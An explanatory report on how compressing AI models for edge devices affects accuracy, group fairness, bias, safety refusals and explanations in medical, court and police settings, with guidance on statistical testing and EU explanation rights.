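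The researchers tried to repair Med42 by quantizing it to 4 bits again, this time with medical exam questions as the sample texts. Its MedMCQA score rose to 56.1%, twice that of the original model, but its MedQA score fell to 26.6%, close to guessing. Rounding a model's weights cannot teach it medicine, so MedMCQA probably measured something besides medical knowledge here. This is another reason to treat the BioMistral result as weak evidence that medical training makes a model more fragile.

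On HealthBench, each model graded its own answers. Llama's 4-bit version may have given worse advice, or it may have graded more harshly. Twagirayezu and Mitra themselves suspect that self-grading explains Med42's apparent improvement.

The emergency result rests on only 19 conversations. Qwen's fall from 28.9% to 21.2% equals about one and a half conversations going from full marks to zero, and the 95% confidence interval for its original score runs from 9% to 49%. Llama showed the opposite pattern, losing a lot overall but almost nothing on emergencies. These results are a good reason to test emergencies separately, with far more cases and an independent grader, but they do not establish that compression harms emergency advice most.

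When Qwen was compressed to 4 bits, its refusal rate on MedSafetyBench fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer refusals, although its exam scores barely fell. A hospital that checked only exam scores would have missed the drop in refusals. The choice of model mattered even more than compression, since refusal rates ranged from 10% to 75% among the uncompressed models.

All the tests ran on data-center processors with 80 GB of memory. The rounded weights would be the same on a clinic computer, so the scores should be similar there. But some edge chips also round the results that pass between layers, which this study did not test. Its results also don't show how fast a small device would answer.

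### Speech recognition errors by group

Clinics can use speech recognition to write notes, and courts can use it to draft transcripts. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares all three kinds of compression on Whisper, a family of speech recognition models with 39 million to 1.55 billion weights.

Their basic measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. They turn it into the time someone would need to correct the transcript:

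correction time per minute of speech = word error rate × seconds per correction × words per minute.

They assume five seconds per correction. Their main test set, Fair-Speech, contains about 26,000 recordings of 593 people reading commands for a voice assistant, and the speakers reported their own ethnicity.

When the researchers removed half the weights from the largest model, the gap in correction time between Black speakers, whom the model served worst, and Asian speakers, whom it served best, grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech, an increase of 111%. The percentage does not depend on the five-second assumption, which multiplies both figures equally. The gap in word error rate, calculated back from these times, grew from about 7 to 14 errors per 100 words.

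Nearly all of the increase came from Black speakers, whose error rate rose by 7.9 points. The rate rose by 0.4 points for Asian speakers and hardly changed for White speakers. Missing words made up 61% of the increase for Black speakers, which is worrying for a court because a reader can easily overlook a missing "not". Differences in background noise did not explain the gap. A slower decoding method that compares several candidate transcripts reduced the increase from 111% to 86%.

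Quantization had a much smaller effect. Across all the models and test sets, 8-bit versions showed a statistically significant change in only 7 of 427 comparisons for individual groups. One 4-bit version of the largest model did significantly worse for only one of the seven accents in Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, by 0.7 points.

Pruning half the weights also did not save more memory than 8-bit quantization, which degraded the model much less. If a device stores the remaining weights at 16 bits each, plus one bit per original weight to mark which ones remain, it needs an average of 9 bits per original weight, compared with 8 for 8-bit quantization.

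Small models tolerate quantization less well. At 4 bits, the smallest Whisper model made more errors for all seven accents, from 5 points more for Canadian speakers to 13 points more for African speakers. It also more often repeated a phrase over and over or produced a transcript several times too long. For speakers of Kanuri, a West African language, this happened in 3 of 66 English recordings before compression and 20 of 66 after. At 16 bits, this model takes up only about 78 MB, so it usually wouldn't need to be compressed that far for use on a phone.

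Distillation narrowed the relative gap between the best- and worst-served groups in 21 of 27 comparisons, but it also raised everyone's error rate. The overall rate rose by as much as 31% of its original value. Narrowing the gap this way does not help a defendant whose testimony is misquoted. One medium-sized student model also widened the gap between ethnic groups.

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, pruned differently. They connected Whisper to a language model, removed whole layers from Whisper and retrained the part that joins the two. Removing 2 of 32 layers improved the overall error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would have concluded that the smaller model was better. With eight layers removed, the error rate was 51.0% for Black speakers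 and 26.5% for Asian speakers, a gap of 24.5 points, up from 13.5.

Retraining the pruned model helped every group, but unequally. With ten layers removed, it recovered 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 for Black speakers. A supplier therefore cannot assume that retraining will reverse the losses for the groups that pruning harmed most.

Both studies found their largest effects in Fair-Speech, so they are not independent evidence about different speakers. On Common Voice, Kolluri and colleagues found that speakers with South Asian accents had about 1.4 times the error rate of US speakers both before and after pruning, but Ginjala and colleagues found wider accent gaps on the same dataset with their own method. All of these recordings are of people reading aloud, and a frightened witness or a patient in pain may be much harder to transcribe.

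### Bias in quantized language models

A language model that summarizes police reports or medical records might also treat groups differently after compression. Researchers often test for this with BBQ, a set of short stories and questions about people from different social groups. Some stories leave out the fact needed to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown". A model shows bias if it instead picks the person who fits a stereotype.

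Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three models 12,148 of these unanswerable questions, five times each. Of the questions that never drew a stereotyped answer from the original model, 0.1–0.9% drew at least one from the 8-bit version, 2.2–5.6% from the 4-bit version and 6–21% from the 3-bit version. "Unknown" answers fell from 76% to 63% at 3 bits. The models' answers were partly random, so a few would have changed without compression, but the low 8-bit figures suggest that chance explains little of the 3-bit result.

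Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) got a different result in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*. They tested 50 quantized versions of ten models on the full set of BBQ questions, including those whose stories contain the answer. Biased answers became less common in 26 versions, but 20 of these also said "unknown" more often when the story contained the answer. One story describes two truck drivers and makes clear which of them has an exclusive credit card. A small model called SmolLM2 chose the wrong driver before quantization and afterward said the answer could not be determined. Across all the questions, its biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and its needless "unknown" answers rose by 16, while its accuracy fell by less than half a point.

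The two studies may conflict partly because they used different models and questions, and because Paxton and colleagues did not test 3 bits. The wording of the instructions also matters. In only 14 of their 50 versions did bias change in the same direction under all five wordings, so two studies that each use a different wording can easily reach opposite conclusions.

The choice of bias measure can also reverse a result. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that quantization seemed to reduce stereotypes when they compared the probabilities a model gave to stereotyped and opposite sentences. But in the text the models wrote, stereotypes and unfair choices generally increased, although toxic language became less common at low precision. The researchers' explanation for the apparent reduction is that a quantized model assigns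 less confidence to both sentences, which narrows the gap between their probabilities without making the model less biased. The written answers matter more in a clinic or a court because people act on them.

Marcuzzi and colleagues found 8-bit models mostly close to the originals, with exceptions. In one test, models judged from personal details whether someone had a high income. Llama's rate of yes answers differed between men and women by 6.1 percentage points in the original model, 13.8 in one 8-bit version and 0.2 in a 4-bit version. The test had only 200 questions, and results this erratic are a reason to use more.

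Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions and found no general trend toward more or less bias. But across the quantized versions of one Qwen model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%. The 4-bit models changed their behavior four to six times as often as the 8-bit models, and larger models were not consistently more stable.

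These studies support compressing to 8 bits rather than 4, but their results cannot be used to predict which group a particular 4-bit model will treat worse. Most of their questions are invented or taken from old datasets, so a police force would still have to test the model on the kind of reports it will summarize.

### Reducing the damage

Quantization-aware training can limit the damage from rounding, but it needs training data and computing power, and the data can introduce new problems. Twagirayezu and Mitra tried a related method that needs less computing power, training a small add-on for each of five 4-bit models with 1,000 MedQA questions. Scores on MedMCQA improved for four of the five models, but scores on MedQA, the source of the training questions, got worse for four.

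Engineers can also give more bits to the parts of a model that are most sensitive to rounding. They usually measure sensitivity by how much rounding changes the average error, but FairQuant, a method for medical images, measures it separately for each group (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026).

FairQuant first estimates how much each group's error would change if a weight were zero. The estimate is

importance = (slope × weight)²,

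where the slope is how quickly the group's error changes as the weight changes. The software averages this over each channel, a set of weights that share the same number of bits, and expresses the result as a share of the group's total. Each channel then keeps its highest share from any group. Suppose a channel accounts for 1% of the total importance for patients with light skin and 6% for patients with dark skin. Its score is 6%, so it is likely to keep more bits than an average over all patients would give it.

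In one version, the 20% of channels with the lowest scores get 2 bits, the next 40% get 4 and the top 40% get 8. In another, the model adjusts the number of bits during training. Both versions train the model further to minimize

average error + 0.5 × (highest group error − lowest group error),

and the version that adjusts the bits adds a penalty for using more of them.

Woergaard and Selvan tested the method on two collections of skin images, one grouped by skin type and the other by sex. The table shows overall accuracy, then accuracy for the worst-served group, in percent. The FairQuant results are for the version that learns how many bits to use.

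| Image model and grouping | Original, 32 bits | 8 bits throughout | 4 bits throughout | FairQuant, 4.1–4.4 bits on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyViT, skin type | 56.3 / 50.0 | 55.5 / 49.5 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 53.6 / 48.2 |
| ResNet18, skin type | 50.6 / 44.1 | 50.5 / 44.0 | 23.4 / 19.0 | 45.3 / 41.5 |
| DeiT-Tiny, sex | 81.3 / 81.0 | 81.3 / 81.0 | 81.4 / 79.1 | 81.1 / 79.3 |

Plain 8-bit quantization again did almost no harm. At 4 bits, TinyViT's accuracy collapsed. DeiT-Tiny's overall accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy for its worst-served group fell by almost 2 points. FairQuant prevented that collapse in TinyViT but barely helped DeiT-Tiny, which did better with the fixed mixture of 2, 4 and 8 bits. That version averaged 5 bits and reached 82.9% accuracy for the worst-served group.

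The table does not show how much of the benefit comes from taking groups into account, because FairQuant's models had ten extra rounds of training and the plain 4-bit models had none. It does not include a 4-bit model with the same extra training but no information about groups. Training alone can help, since one FairQuant model ended up 8 points more accurate than its uncompressed original.

A small gap between groups is also a poor goal by itself. The collapsed TinyViT had a gap of only 1.9 points between skin types, compared with 12.6 for the original, because it was wrong about nearly everyone. Woergaard and Selvan saw a milder loss of accuracy in every group when they put more weight on the difference between groups. The method also needs images with reliable group labels, and a hospital may not record skin type.

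*FairCompressAgent* (Guo and Shi, 2026) tested 40 ways of compressing another skin image model. The goal was to lose at most one point of average precision (how often the model's diagnoses were right, averaged over diseases and skin tones) without widening the gap between light and dark skin. None of the eight settings that only pruned the model or the eight that only quantized it met both conditions, even though both methods accounted for skin tone.

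Low-rank factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with two narrow ones, succeeded in five of eight settings. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and replacing it with two tables joined by 512 intermediate values reduces that to 4.2 million. The best setting cut storage by 60% and slightly improved both precision and the gap. No setting met a stricter limit on the gap. The comparison put pruning and quantization at a disadvantage, because every setting had only two rounds of retraining and the software still stored the pruned and quantized weights at full size.

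### Choosing within a memory limit

If the original model fits on the device and runs fast enough, there is no reason to compress it. Otherwise, an 8-bit version should be the default if it fits. 8-bit versions came close to the originals in medical exams, speech recognition and skin images, and the exceptions were mostly small or came from tests with few cases.

When the preferred model fits only at 4 bits, the supplier has a harder choice between using it at that precision and switching to a smaller model at higher precision. The BBQ results from Paxton and colleagues allow a comparison of the two options.

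| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 4 | about 4 GB | 87.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 8 | about 4 GB | 85.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 16 | about 3.4 GB | 68.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 4 | about 6 GB | 91.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 16 | about 8 GB | 72.1% |

The larger model at 4 bits does better than the smaller one at 8 bits each time, though only narrowly for the two Qwen3 models that need 4 GB. When the gap is that small, the smaller model at 8 bits may be the better choice for a hospital, because it will probably behave much like the uncompressed model, so earlier trials of that model remain useful. It should also run faster. When the gap is as wide as it is for the Gemma models, the larger model is worth the extra testing.

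A supplier that needs to compress a model to 4 bits should try quantization-aware training and keep more bits in the sensitive parts of the model. It should not use 3 bits for a language model that handles decisions about people, because Rath and Maliakkal found so many new stereotyped answers at that level. A smaller or distilled model is a better way to save that much memory, as long as its higher error rate still meets the requirement for every group.

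Pruning needs the strongest justification. Removing whole layers or units may be worthwhile when speed matters, as in live transcription, but the supplier should then choose the version with the best results for the worst-served group. The smallest sensor chips may require combining several compression methods. If no version that fits the device meets the limits for every group, the buyer should pay for more memory or send the cases to a server.

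## Testing the compressed model on the device

Before a compressed model goes into use, someone has to check that it still meets the buyer's limits. Suppliers often approve it if its accuracy is close to the original model's on the same test cases. But compression can correct some of the original model's errors and introduce as many new ones, so accuracy stays the same while different people get the wrong answer.

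### Equal accuracy, different people

Kamal and Talbert (2025), in *Downsized and Compromised?*, measured how often this happens. They trained small neural networks to predict whether a US defendant would reoffend within two years (16,512 defendants), whether a trauma patient was severely injured (50,644 patients), and whether a job applicant would be hired (68,221 applicants). They made an 8-bit version and a pruned version of each model and repeated the whole process ten times, each time testing on a fifth of the people. The table gives the averages, in percent.

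| Task | Version | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Same decision as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Original | 82.6 | 82.9 | |
| | 8 bits | 82.0 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
| | Pruned | 70.8 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| Severe injury | Original | 84.0 | 73.2 | |
| | 8 bits | 83.8 | 72.4 | 96.0 |
| | Pruned | 83.6 | 68.7 | 92.4 |
| Hiring | Original | 77.8 | 82.1 | |
| | 8 bits | 77.8 | 82.2 | 97.0 |
| | Pruned | 77.8 | 81.2 | 95.4 |

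All three hiring models were right 77.8% of the time, but the 8-bit version gave a different result from the original for about 3% of applicants, or some 400 of the 13,600 tested. In the reoffending task, 8-bit quantization lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but changed the prediction for more than one in ten defendants.

Pruning the trauma model lowered its accuracy by 0.4 points but its sensitivity by 4.5 points. The published figures imply that about 32% of the patients were severely injured. At that rate, the original model would miss 86 severe injuries and raise 75 false alarms per 1,000 patients, while the pruned model would miss 100 and raise 64. Accuracy barely changes because the avoided false alarms nearly offset the extra misses, but missing a severe injury is usually much worse than calling a trauma team unnecessarily. Lowering the model's threshold might recover some of the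 missed cases, but the supplier would then have to test the new setting on other patients.

### Gains and losses in one test

In one run of the reoffending task reported by Kamal and Talbert, the original and 8-bit models made the same prediction for 2,977 of about 3,300 defendants, which leaves about 326 flips. Because there are only two possible predictions, every flip turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If this run lost the average 0.6 points of accuracy, the 8-bit model gave about 20 fewer right answers than the original, so about 173 flips were from right to wrong and about 153 from wrong to right.

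| | 8-bit model right | 8-bit model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 2,555 | 173 |
| **Original wrong** | 153 | 422 |

McNemar's test shows whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It uses only the cases that changed:

χ² = (losses − gains)² / (losses + gains).

The statistics guide *Biostatistics* applies the formula to 156 patients before and after back surgery. After the operation, 37 patients had gained the ability to walk more than 500 meters and 20 had lost it. The formula gives 17²/57, or 5.07, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance only 2.4% of the time. For the defendants, it gives 20²/326, or 1.23. If each flip were equally likely to help or to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 27% of tests, so the loss of accuracy is not statistically significant.

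McNemar's test only compares the number of correct answers lost with the number gained. If the compressed model had spoiled 1,000 answers and corrected 1,000 others, the test statistic would be zero. A new error can keep a defendant in jail, and correcting other people's scores does not help the 173 defendants who lost a correct answer.

The original model was wrong about the other 153, so the flips do not prove that it was better. But the prediction for about one defendant in ten depended on which version of the model an engineer had installed, and a court should find that hard to accept. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that researchers have questioned the procedural fairness of high-stakes decisions for this reason.

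### Compression or retraining?

Kamal and Talbert used an ordinary chi-squared test, rather than McNemar's test, to compare how many people each model labeled likely to reoffend. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, points out that the ordinary test assumes all observations are independent. Here each defendant appears twice, once for each model. In one run, the original model labeled 1,664 people likely to reoffend and the 8-bit version labeled 1,604. The ordinary test gives a probability of about 14% that chance alone would produce such a difference. If about 340 people's labels changed, as the average agreement suggests, the probability under McNemar's test is near 0.1%.

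The study found no significant shift in nine of the ten 8-bit reoffending models, but its test was too weak to give much confidence in that result. The same weak test did detect a shift in eight of the ten 8-bit hiring models, so the few flips there must have been mostly in one direction.

The study also cannot show how many flips compression caused, because Kamal and Talbert trained the 8-bit models with simulated rounding and then trained them a little further, and extra training changes some decisions even without compression. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on random resamples of similar data about defendants. For nearly a quarter of the people they tested, the models split almost evenly. Their results imply that two such models would disagree about at least 15% of people, which is more than the 10% that Kamal and Talbert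 found after compression. The comparison is rough, because resampling also changes the training data. A fair control would be to give the original model the same extra training without the rounding and count its flips too.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) avoided the problem by converting finished models without retraining them. After one kind of 8-bit conversion, ResNet-50, a common image model, changed its answer on 4.07% of 7,854 photographs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. The converted model made 114 new errors and corrected 102 old ones, and most of the other flips replaced one wrong answer with another. None of the 34 conversions that kept the full 32 bits changed any decisions, so the rounding caused these flips.

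Quantization software uses a few sample images to set the range of values for each layer. When Rane made two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 using different sets of 256 sample images, the two versions classified 3.44% of the photographs differently. A supplier that repeats the conversion therefore has a new model to test, even if the settings are the same.

These results also qualify the previous section's advice to use 8 bits by default. Two other image models, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, lost between 2.6 and 84 points of accuracy with the converters' documented settings. An ordinary accuracy check would catch those losses, but not the flips in ResNet-50.

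Language models behave similarly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that most quantized models stayed within 1% of the original's accuracy but changed many answers. Even in a model with 70 billion weights, 3–8% of answers flipped at 4 bits. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion weights on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit version changed 5.0% of the answers, although its accuracy was 49.5% against the original's 49.6%. A version with about 6 bits per weight scored 49.8% but disagreed with the 8-bit version on 15.8% of the questions.

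Some changes in a language model's answers are not caused by compression. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that such changes often occur in unoptimized models. The tester should therefore run the original model twice under the same conditions and use the number of changed answers as a baseline.

### Small models and hard cases

*What do compressed deep neural networks forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) found that pruned image models could keep their overall accuracy while getting much worse at recognizing underrepresented classes.

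A more recent study shows a similar pattern in models that are small from the start. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 image models with between 22,000 and 19.8 million weights on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, such as leopards and maple trees. In one family of models, the smallest classified about 41.7% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the largest, with 4.7 million weights, about 75.3%.

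To see whether the two models failed on the same images, the researchers calculated their error overlap:

error overlap = images both models got wrong / images at least one got wrong.

The smallest model made about 5,830 errors and the largest about 2,470. If the small model had repeated every error of the large one, the overlap would have been 2,470/5,830, or 0.42. If the errors had been unrelated, it would have been 0.21. The actual overlap was 0.35, so the small model correctly identified roughly 320 images that the large one got wrong.

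Alnemari and colleagues conclude that shrinking the model changed the identity of 65% of the errors. That overstates the effect, because most of the mismatch comes from the small model making many more errors. Chance in training also contributes, since two of the smallest models that differed only in their random starting points had an overlap of 0.70, not 1.

The accuracy gap between the smallest and largest models was wider on hard classes than on easy ones. On the five hardest classes, accuracy was 10% for the smallest model and 53% for the largest. On the five easiest, it was 78% and 94%.

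The smallest model also appeared to be the best calibrated. Its average confidence was 42.5%, almost the same as its accuracy, whereas a model with 1.2 million weights had an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 72%. These averages can match even when a model is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but the smallest model's confidence averaged 57% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. A clinic would still need to check the model's calibration at each level of confidence before relying on it.

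The researchers used CIFAR-100 photographs, not medical images, and trained each model separately instead of compressing a large one. Every class in CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs, so the results concern classes that are hard to recognize, not rare ones. They are a good reason to test a small medical model on each disease separately, but they are no basis for predicting how many cases of a rare disease it would miss.

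### Testing the final file on the target chip

The supplier should test the exact file it will deliver, on the chip that will run it. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file on several processors. Two that used the same low-level code for whole-number arithmetic gave the same answers on all 1,000 test images. Pairs that used different code gave different answers on 35 to 42 of the images, although the uncompressed model's answers were identical within every pair tested. The differences arise when the processors round the results that pass between layers.

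*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) found no such differences. Two ARM processors, the type found in most phones, produced identical outputs for 500 images with each of two 8-bit models. The 8-bit models still gave different answers from their originals on 40 and 34 images. The two studies used different software to run the models, which may explain the conflicting results. A buyer therefore can't tell from the chip's name whether an earlier test still applies.

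A test on the device can also uncover complete failures. On one Qualcomm chip, the software ignored the scales stored in the model file, and the accuracy of Shin's 8-bit model fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. Qualcomm's quantization tool brought accuracy back to 73.5%. Speed needs checking too, since the 8-bit model ran about 1.7 times slower than the uncompressed one on two of the four ordinary processors.

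The test should use images or recordings from the place where the device will work and put them through the same steps as in real use, including focusing, cropping and resizing. In one of Shin's comparisons, resizing and cropping the images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times as much as quantization did. A test that starts from prepared files can miss errors introduced by these steps.

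### Counting flips

The tester should run the original model on the same cases as the compressed one and count separately the right answers that became wrong and the wrong answers that became right. *GHOST-Q* (2026), a study of quantized models that answer questions about images, does this for each model and dataset. The tester should also count new misses separately from new false alarms.

Testers can find the decisions that compression changed by comparing the two models' outputs, without knowing the correct diagnosis for every case. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, compared the outputs of mammography models that classified growths as malignant or benign, before and after 8-bit quantization. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 66.5%. In the 123 of 1,152 predictions where the outputs differed most, the 8-bit model was right 30.1%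 of the time, compared with 70.8% elsewhere. The original model was right about 70% of the time in those 123 cases, so most of the changes did harm.

When there are only two possible answers, any change in accuracy comes from the flips, the cases where the compressed model's answer differs from the original's. A hospital with thousands of undiagnosed images can run both models on all of them and ask a radiologist to examine only the flips, without revealing which model gave which answer. This shows how much better or worse the compressed model is than the original. To find out whether the compressed model meets the buyer's limits on misses and false alarms, the hospital still needs a separate set of fully diagnosed cases.

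Rane offers a first check that takes little effort. Before converting a model, the tester picks the 200 cases on which its two most likely answers are closest. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed 51 of these answers, compared with 10 of 200 chosen at random. A set of this kind detected all 40 conversions of image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. It works well to warn engineers of a problem, but it can't estimate how often decisions would change in a clinic because it deliberately contains the most doubtful cases.

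The tester should also count flips for each group of people. In one run of Kamal and Talbert's study, predictions of reoffending fell from 1,664 to 1,604. They fell from 238 to 213 among women (11%) and from 1,426 to 1,391 among men (2%). These totals do not show whether the new predictions were more accurate, which a court would want to know before using the model.

Small groups may have too few flips for the usual version of McNemar's test. Suppose a group has eight flips, and seven of them turn a right answer wrong. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* describes an exact version, which gives a probability of 7% for a split at least this uneven, and a less conservative "mid-p" version, which gives 4%. Only the mid-p result is significant at the usual 5% level. When the harm is serious, the tester should investigate a split like this whichever version is used, and collect more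 cases from that group.

### How much worse is acceptable

In a non-inferiority test, the supplier must show that compression has not reduced the model's performance by more than the buyer will accept. The buyer sets this limit, called the margin, before the test, and the compressed model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below it. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a large loss.

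For a paired test, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

(losses − gains)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(losses + gains)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of people tested. For the 3,303 defendants, it runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.7. The 8-bit model would pass with a margin of 2 points and fail with a margin of 1, even though McNemar's test found no significant loss.

A fixed tolerance without a confidence interval is not enough. *GHOST-Q* uses 2 points as a convenient limit for reporting one set of results, and rightly says that this is not a statistical test of equivalence. Rane set a margin of 1 point in advance and required the whole confidence interval to stay inside it. ResNet-50 passed even though 4.07% of its decisions changed, so a buyer may also want to limit the share of changed decisions. That limit should be strict if the buyer is relying on a clinical trial of the original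 model, because each changed decision is a case in which the device behaves differently from the model that was tested.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate each need their own margin. The pruned trauma model's average accuracy fell by less than 1 point, but its sensitivity fell by more than 4 points, which would exceed a 2-point margin. The buyer can choose the margin by working out how many people it would affect. If a health service screens 100,000 people with diabetes and 7% need a referral, a 1-point loss of sensitivity means 70 more missed patients.

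The compressed model also has to meet the original requirement. If the original model already missed too many people, a compressed version that performs the same should fail.

### How many cases the test needs

A model that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* cases without an error, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For Rane's conversions with no flips in 7,854 images, this limit is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,600.

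To show that errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a supplier needs 30,000 cases without an error. If one error turns up in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim takes about 47,000 cases. Repeated photographs of the same people add less information than photographs of new people. In the police test, seven recruits caused all 12 false alerts. For a claim about missed diagnoses, the 30,000 cases must all be people who have the disease.

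Comparing two models takes fewer cases if they rarely disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a given loss, the number needed is roughly

*n* = 7.8 × flip rate / loss²,

with the flip rate and the loss written as fractions. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) calculates that 500 questions can reliably detect a loss of only about 4 points when 10% of the answers flip, and 2.8 points when 5% do. Detecting a loss of 1 point takes about 7,800 cases at a flip rate of 10%. The same formula gives the size of a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, if the compressed model is in fact no worse.

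When the test measures sensitivity, all 7,800 cases must be people with the disease. If 7% of patients need a referral, the clinic would have to screen more than 110,000 people to find them, so in practice the supplier has to use stored images of confirmed cases. Those images should come from cameras and patients like the clinic's. If the buyer wants the same assurance for a particular group, the test needs 7,800 cases from that group.

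Many published tests are much smaller. *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026) compares 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a brain tumor model on 573 images. Accuracy rose from 82.20% to 82.37%, or one more correct image, and the paper concludes that the model's decisions stayed almost exactly the same. That is probably true, since 16-bit versions changed at most 0.33% of decisions in Rane's tests, but the two accuracy figures alone are not enough to show it.

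A hospital or police force that cannot collect enough cases to check a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000 should not accept the claim. If it can test only 3,000 people and finds no errors, it has evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and it should use the device only where an error rate that high would be tolerable.

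## Checking that the explanations still hold

A compressed model can reach the same decision as the original for a different reason. If the supplier based its explanations on the original model, they may mislead a patient or defendant about how the device handled their case, even when the device has passed every accuracy test.

### What a patient, suspect or defendant can demand

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when an organization bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the model's internal reasoning,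 so a police force could probably comply by telling a suspect that the software proposed his photograph and an examiner agreed, without saying which features of the face matched. EU or national law can make exceptions to this right.

The right in Article 86 covers few patients. Reed Smith notes that medical devices fall under Annex I, so a patient wrongly cleared by a retinal camera apparently cannot use that right. Annex III, however, includes emergency triage systems.

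It is also unclear whether people can use the right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to be in force. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so an organization might argue that it owes nobody an explanation until December 2027.

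The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has stricter requirements for fully automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told her it had given certain personal data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the company's explanation suggested she was creditworthy, although the score used against her indicated the opposite.

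The Court of Justice held that the applicant could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form that would let her contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough, but the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court's wording matters for edge devices, although the Court did not consider compression. If a device runs a 4-bit model, an explanation computed on the 16-bit original does not describe the procedure applied to the patient.

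A person's signature on a decision does not always take it outside the GDPR rule on automated decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court treated a credit score in an earlier case as an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. But the GDPR does not cover police investigations or criminal trials, which fall under a separate directive. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains a similar right. That is less true for suspects, who cannot rely on the GDPR. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organization BEUC wants Article 86 explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision, as a defendant would need them to be.

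### Four kinds of explanation and their cost

A heat map colors the parts of an image that most supported the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, starts from a late layer of the network that produces a stack of small grids, each showing where some visual pattern appears. It calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the values in each grid rose, and uses the average as that grid's weight. Then it adds the grids together:

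heat at a point = max(0, *a*₁*F*₁ + *a*₂*F*₂ + …),

where *F* is a grid's value at that point and *a* is the grid's weight. This takes one run forward through the network and one backward to find the slopes. Software on small devices often supports only the forward run, and the backward one needs extra memory to hold the results of each layer.

LIME produces local feature weights, which estimate how much each part of one particular input contributed to the output. For an image, it hides random combinations of patches, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

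output ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …,

where *z* is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A large *w* means that showing the patch raises the output a lot. Combinations that leave most of the image visible count more in the fit. Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, put the cost of LIME and a related method, SHAP, at more than 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. A device that needs a twentieth of a second per run would take at least 50 seconds.

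A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, called a self-explanation. The model generally needs one pass through the network for each word or part of a word, so a 100-word explanation takes at least a hundred times as many passes as a one-word answer. The explanation may also sound plausible without being faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, which is close to what the Court of Justice suggested. To find the smallest such change, the software has to run the model repeatedly on altered versions of the case.

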